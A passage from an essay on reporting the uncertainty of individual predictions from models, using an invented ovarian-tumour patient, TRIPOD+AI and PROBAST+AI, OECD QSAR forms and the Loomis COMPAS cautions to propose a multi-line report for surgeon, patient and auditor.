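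Researchers have more detailed guidelines in TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024. Authors should justify their sample size, explain how they handled missing data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. If they examined differences between hospitals, they should report those too. They should also provide the full model so others can calculate predictions for new patients. A reader could then reproduce Anna's 0.20 but not its interval.

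PROBAST+AI, by Karel Moons and colleagues (2025), is for people who assess such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Assessors also judge whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. For Anna's hospital, they might point out that the Leuven data include only women who had surgery. But this judgement is about the study, so it would be the same for Anna as for a woman with much more typical findings. Riley and colleagues propose also marking down models whose individual estimates are very uncertain. Collins co-wrote the proposal, so future versions of these guidelines may well include it.

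### A form for each chemical

Companies sometimes use a computer model instead of an animal test to predict whether a chemical is harmful. Such a model, called a QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship), predicts a substance's effects from its molecular structure. In 2004 the OECD's member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on five principles for judging these models. A model should have a defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain of applicability is the range of structures and properties for which the model can make reliable predictions.

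Regulators use one reporting form for the model and another for each prediction. On the prediction form, the user identifies the substance and the model version, records the result and explains whether the substance is inside the model's domain. The user also lists similar substances, with their test results where available, and comments on the prediction's uncertainty. Under the OECD's 2023 QSAR Assessment Framework, regulators then check that the inputs are correct, the substance is inside the domain, the prediction is reliable and the result suits the regulatory purpose.

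For Anna, the closest equivalent to the list of similar substances would be the diagnoses of past patients whose findings were most like hers. If the 20 most similar women in the training data all had much larger solid parts than she does, her surgeon would see that the model was extrapolating.

The form leaves some gaps. The comment on uncertainty can be a sentence of plain text, so two users may describe the same prediction quite differently. The form covers one model's prediction, so a regulator won't see that good models disagree unless someone has also run the others. The domain check uses only the inputs, like the out-of-distribution scores described earlier. This matters less for chemicals than for patients, because a molecule has the same structure in every laboratory.

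### Warnings for judges

Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool's maker kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required written cautions in every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores.

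The cautions inform the judge that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high-risk. The scores also come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Two further cautions are that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, with no validation study yet completed for Wisconsin, and that its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing. The court added that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence.

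These warnings are in the right place, next to the score rather than in a technical manual that would be easy to ignore. But they are identical for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to tell whether Loomis's score is more or less certain than the next person's. They also don't cover estimation uncertainty or disagreement between models. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on the case objected that judges can't tell from the warnings how much to discount the scores. A judge who takes the warnings seriously could ignore every score or reduce every score by the same vague amount, and neither would help with the scores that are unusually uncertain.

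### A report for Anna

A useful report needs to address the single case, as the OECD form does, and appear beside the number, as the Loomis cautions do. It also needs to give figures where they exist. In the example table below, Leuven's cancer rate of 37% and the 0.10 threshold are real, but everything about Anna, her hospital, the alternative models and the MRI scan is invented.

| Line | Entry |
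|---|---|
| Outcome | A malignant tumour, confirmed by a pathologist after surgery |
| Comparison group | Women with the same recorded findings who had surgery in Leuven between 1999 and 2015 |
| Estimated risk | 0.20; threshold for specialist surgery 0.10 |
| Limited data | 95% interval 0.07 to 0.46, from 400 patients |
| Other models | 12 of 100 put her below 0.10; 11 of the 12 give little weight to solid parts under 15 mm |
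| Local fit | 74 of the last 200 women here had cancer (37%, as in Leuven), including 11 of the 60 with estimates from 0.10 to 0.30; all inputs present and in the right units |
| Not quantified | Whether a second examiner would measure the solid part the same way; whether women with exactly her findings have the same risk here as in Leuven |
| What could change the decision | An MRI scan |

Nobody can check the estimate without the first two lines. The interval holds the modelling choices fixed. For the count of models, the developers kept the patients fixed, changed the model's type and settings, and included only alternatives with an AUROC within 0.01 of the main model's. The 12% is the share of these models that put Anna below the threshold, not the chance that she is below it. If the developers had added another 20 models that give little weight to small solid parts, and all 20 had put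 her below 0.10, the share would have been 32 of 120, or 27%. The reason the models disagree is often more useful than the count. Anna's solid part is 12 mm, so it would be sensible to have someone look at it again.

Of the 60 women with middling estimates in the local data, 18% had cancer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 30%. That fits an estimate of 20%, although Anna's combination of findings could still be an exception.

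The last line is the most likely to affect what happens next. Suppose that, among women with findings like Anna's, MRI correctly identifies 90% of cancers and 80% of benign tumours. The scan would look benign for 66 of 100 such women, 2 of whom would have cancer, a risk of 0.03. It would look malignant for the other 34, 18 of whom would have cancer, a risk of 0.53. Operating only on those 34 gains 1.46 units per woman on average, compared with 1 for operating on everyone. The scan is therefore worthwhile if it harms Anna less than about half as much as an unneeded operation would.

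MRI would also make the width of the interval much less important. If Anna's risk before the scan were really 0.46, a benign-looking result would lower it to just under 0.10. If it were really 0.07, a malignant-looking result would raise it to 0.25. A given scan result would therefore lead to the same decision wherever in the interval her risk lay. This depends on the accuracy figures for MRI, which a real report would need to support with separate evidence.

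### Three readers

The surgeon needs a version she can read in under a minute:

> The patient's estimated risk of a malignant tumour is **0.20**, above the 0.10 threshold for specialist surgery. Because the data are limited, the estimate has a range of 0.07 to 0.46. Of 100 comparable models, 12 put her risk below the threshold, mostly because they give little weight to small solid parts, and hers is 12 mm. Estimates near 0.20 have agreed with results at this hospital, but nobody has repeated the measurement of the solid part. An MRI scan could change the decision.

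This leaves out how the developers chose the 100 models, the counts behind the local check and the details of the training data. The surgeon is unlikely to use them during a consultation, but she should be able to open them. It keeps the threshold because the count of 12 is meaningless without it. If the local check had failed, the software would need to show that first and withhold the 0.20 until someone found the cause, because the surgeon might otherwise remember the number and forget the warning.

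Anna's version is in ordinary language:

> We used a computer model to help judge whether your tumour is cancer. Of 100 women with results like yours, about 20 have cancer and 80 do not. We can't tell yet which group you are in. The figure of 20 is uncertain, and some other good models would give a lower one. On average, an operation by a cancer specialist is still the better choice, but an MRI scan first could change that. The model used your age (47), the size of the tumour (72 mm across, with a solid part of 12 mm) and your raised CA125. Please tell us if any of these details look wrong. You can also ask for the range around the estimate, or for another doctor's opinion.

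The interval is available on request because the evidence on displays favours offering a range to those who want it. The count of models becomes half a sentence, since "12 of 100" is easy to confuse with "20 of 100". Anna's version also lists the facts that the model used, which the surgeon's leaves out. She may notice a mistake that nobody else would, and she can't challenge the result without knowing what went into it.

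The auditor needs the whole table and the material behind it, including the model version, the exact inputs and their units, the method for the interval, and all 100 alternative models with their accuracy and their estimates for Anna. With those estimates, an auditor can recalculate the count for a threshold of 0.15 or check whether the developers left out models that disagreed. The hospital should also record what the surgeon saw, what she decided and what the pathologist found. The system's logs would be a natural place to keep these records, and Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to describe, where relevant, how users can collect and interpret such logs.

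The auditor's version omits Anna's name and the advice to her, because the auditor is checking the model rather than treating her. One diagnosis can't show whether 0.20 was right. With several hundred reports, however, an auditor can check whether about a fifth of the women with estimates near 0.20 had cancer, and whether some groups consistently get wider intervals or fewer predictions.

### Why not one score

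Combining these lines into a single confidence score would hide information that each patient needs. Suppose a hospital marks the interval, the agreement between models and the local fit out of 10, then takes the average. Anna gets 3, 9 and 9, and another woman gets 9, 9 and 3, so both score 7. But Anna should consider an MRI scan, while the other woman's doctor should first find out why the model fits so badly, perhaps because someone entered the solid tissue by volume.

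Any weights for such a score would also be arbitrary, because the parts have no common unit. One is a range of risks, another is a count that depends on which models the developers tried, and the local fit is a comparison of groups. The items on the "not quantified" line have no number, so the hospital would have to guess a number for each or leave them out.

In principle, probability could provide a common unit. The developers could assign a probability to every model and every possible difference between hospitals, then calculate one overall distribution for Anna's risk. The earlier calculation did this for one kind of shift and gave her a wider interval, 0.04 to 0.58. If Anna had to decide today, the average of such an overall distribution would be the right figure to use. But a surgeon who saw only 0.04 to 0.58 couldn't tell how much of the width came from the small sample and how much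 from a guess about Anna's hospital, which a year of local records might largely replace.

Software that refers cases automatically needs a definite rule, but the rule doesn't have to add the parts together. The software can first check the local fit, then check whether the interval or the other models' predictions cross the threshold, and attach the reason to each referral. The doctor who receives Anna's case would then know that the open question is about a 12 mm piece of solid tissue.
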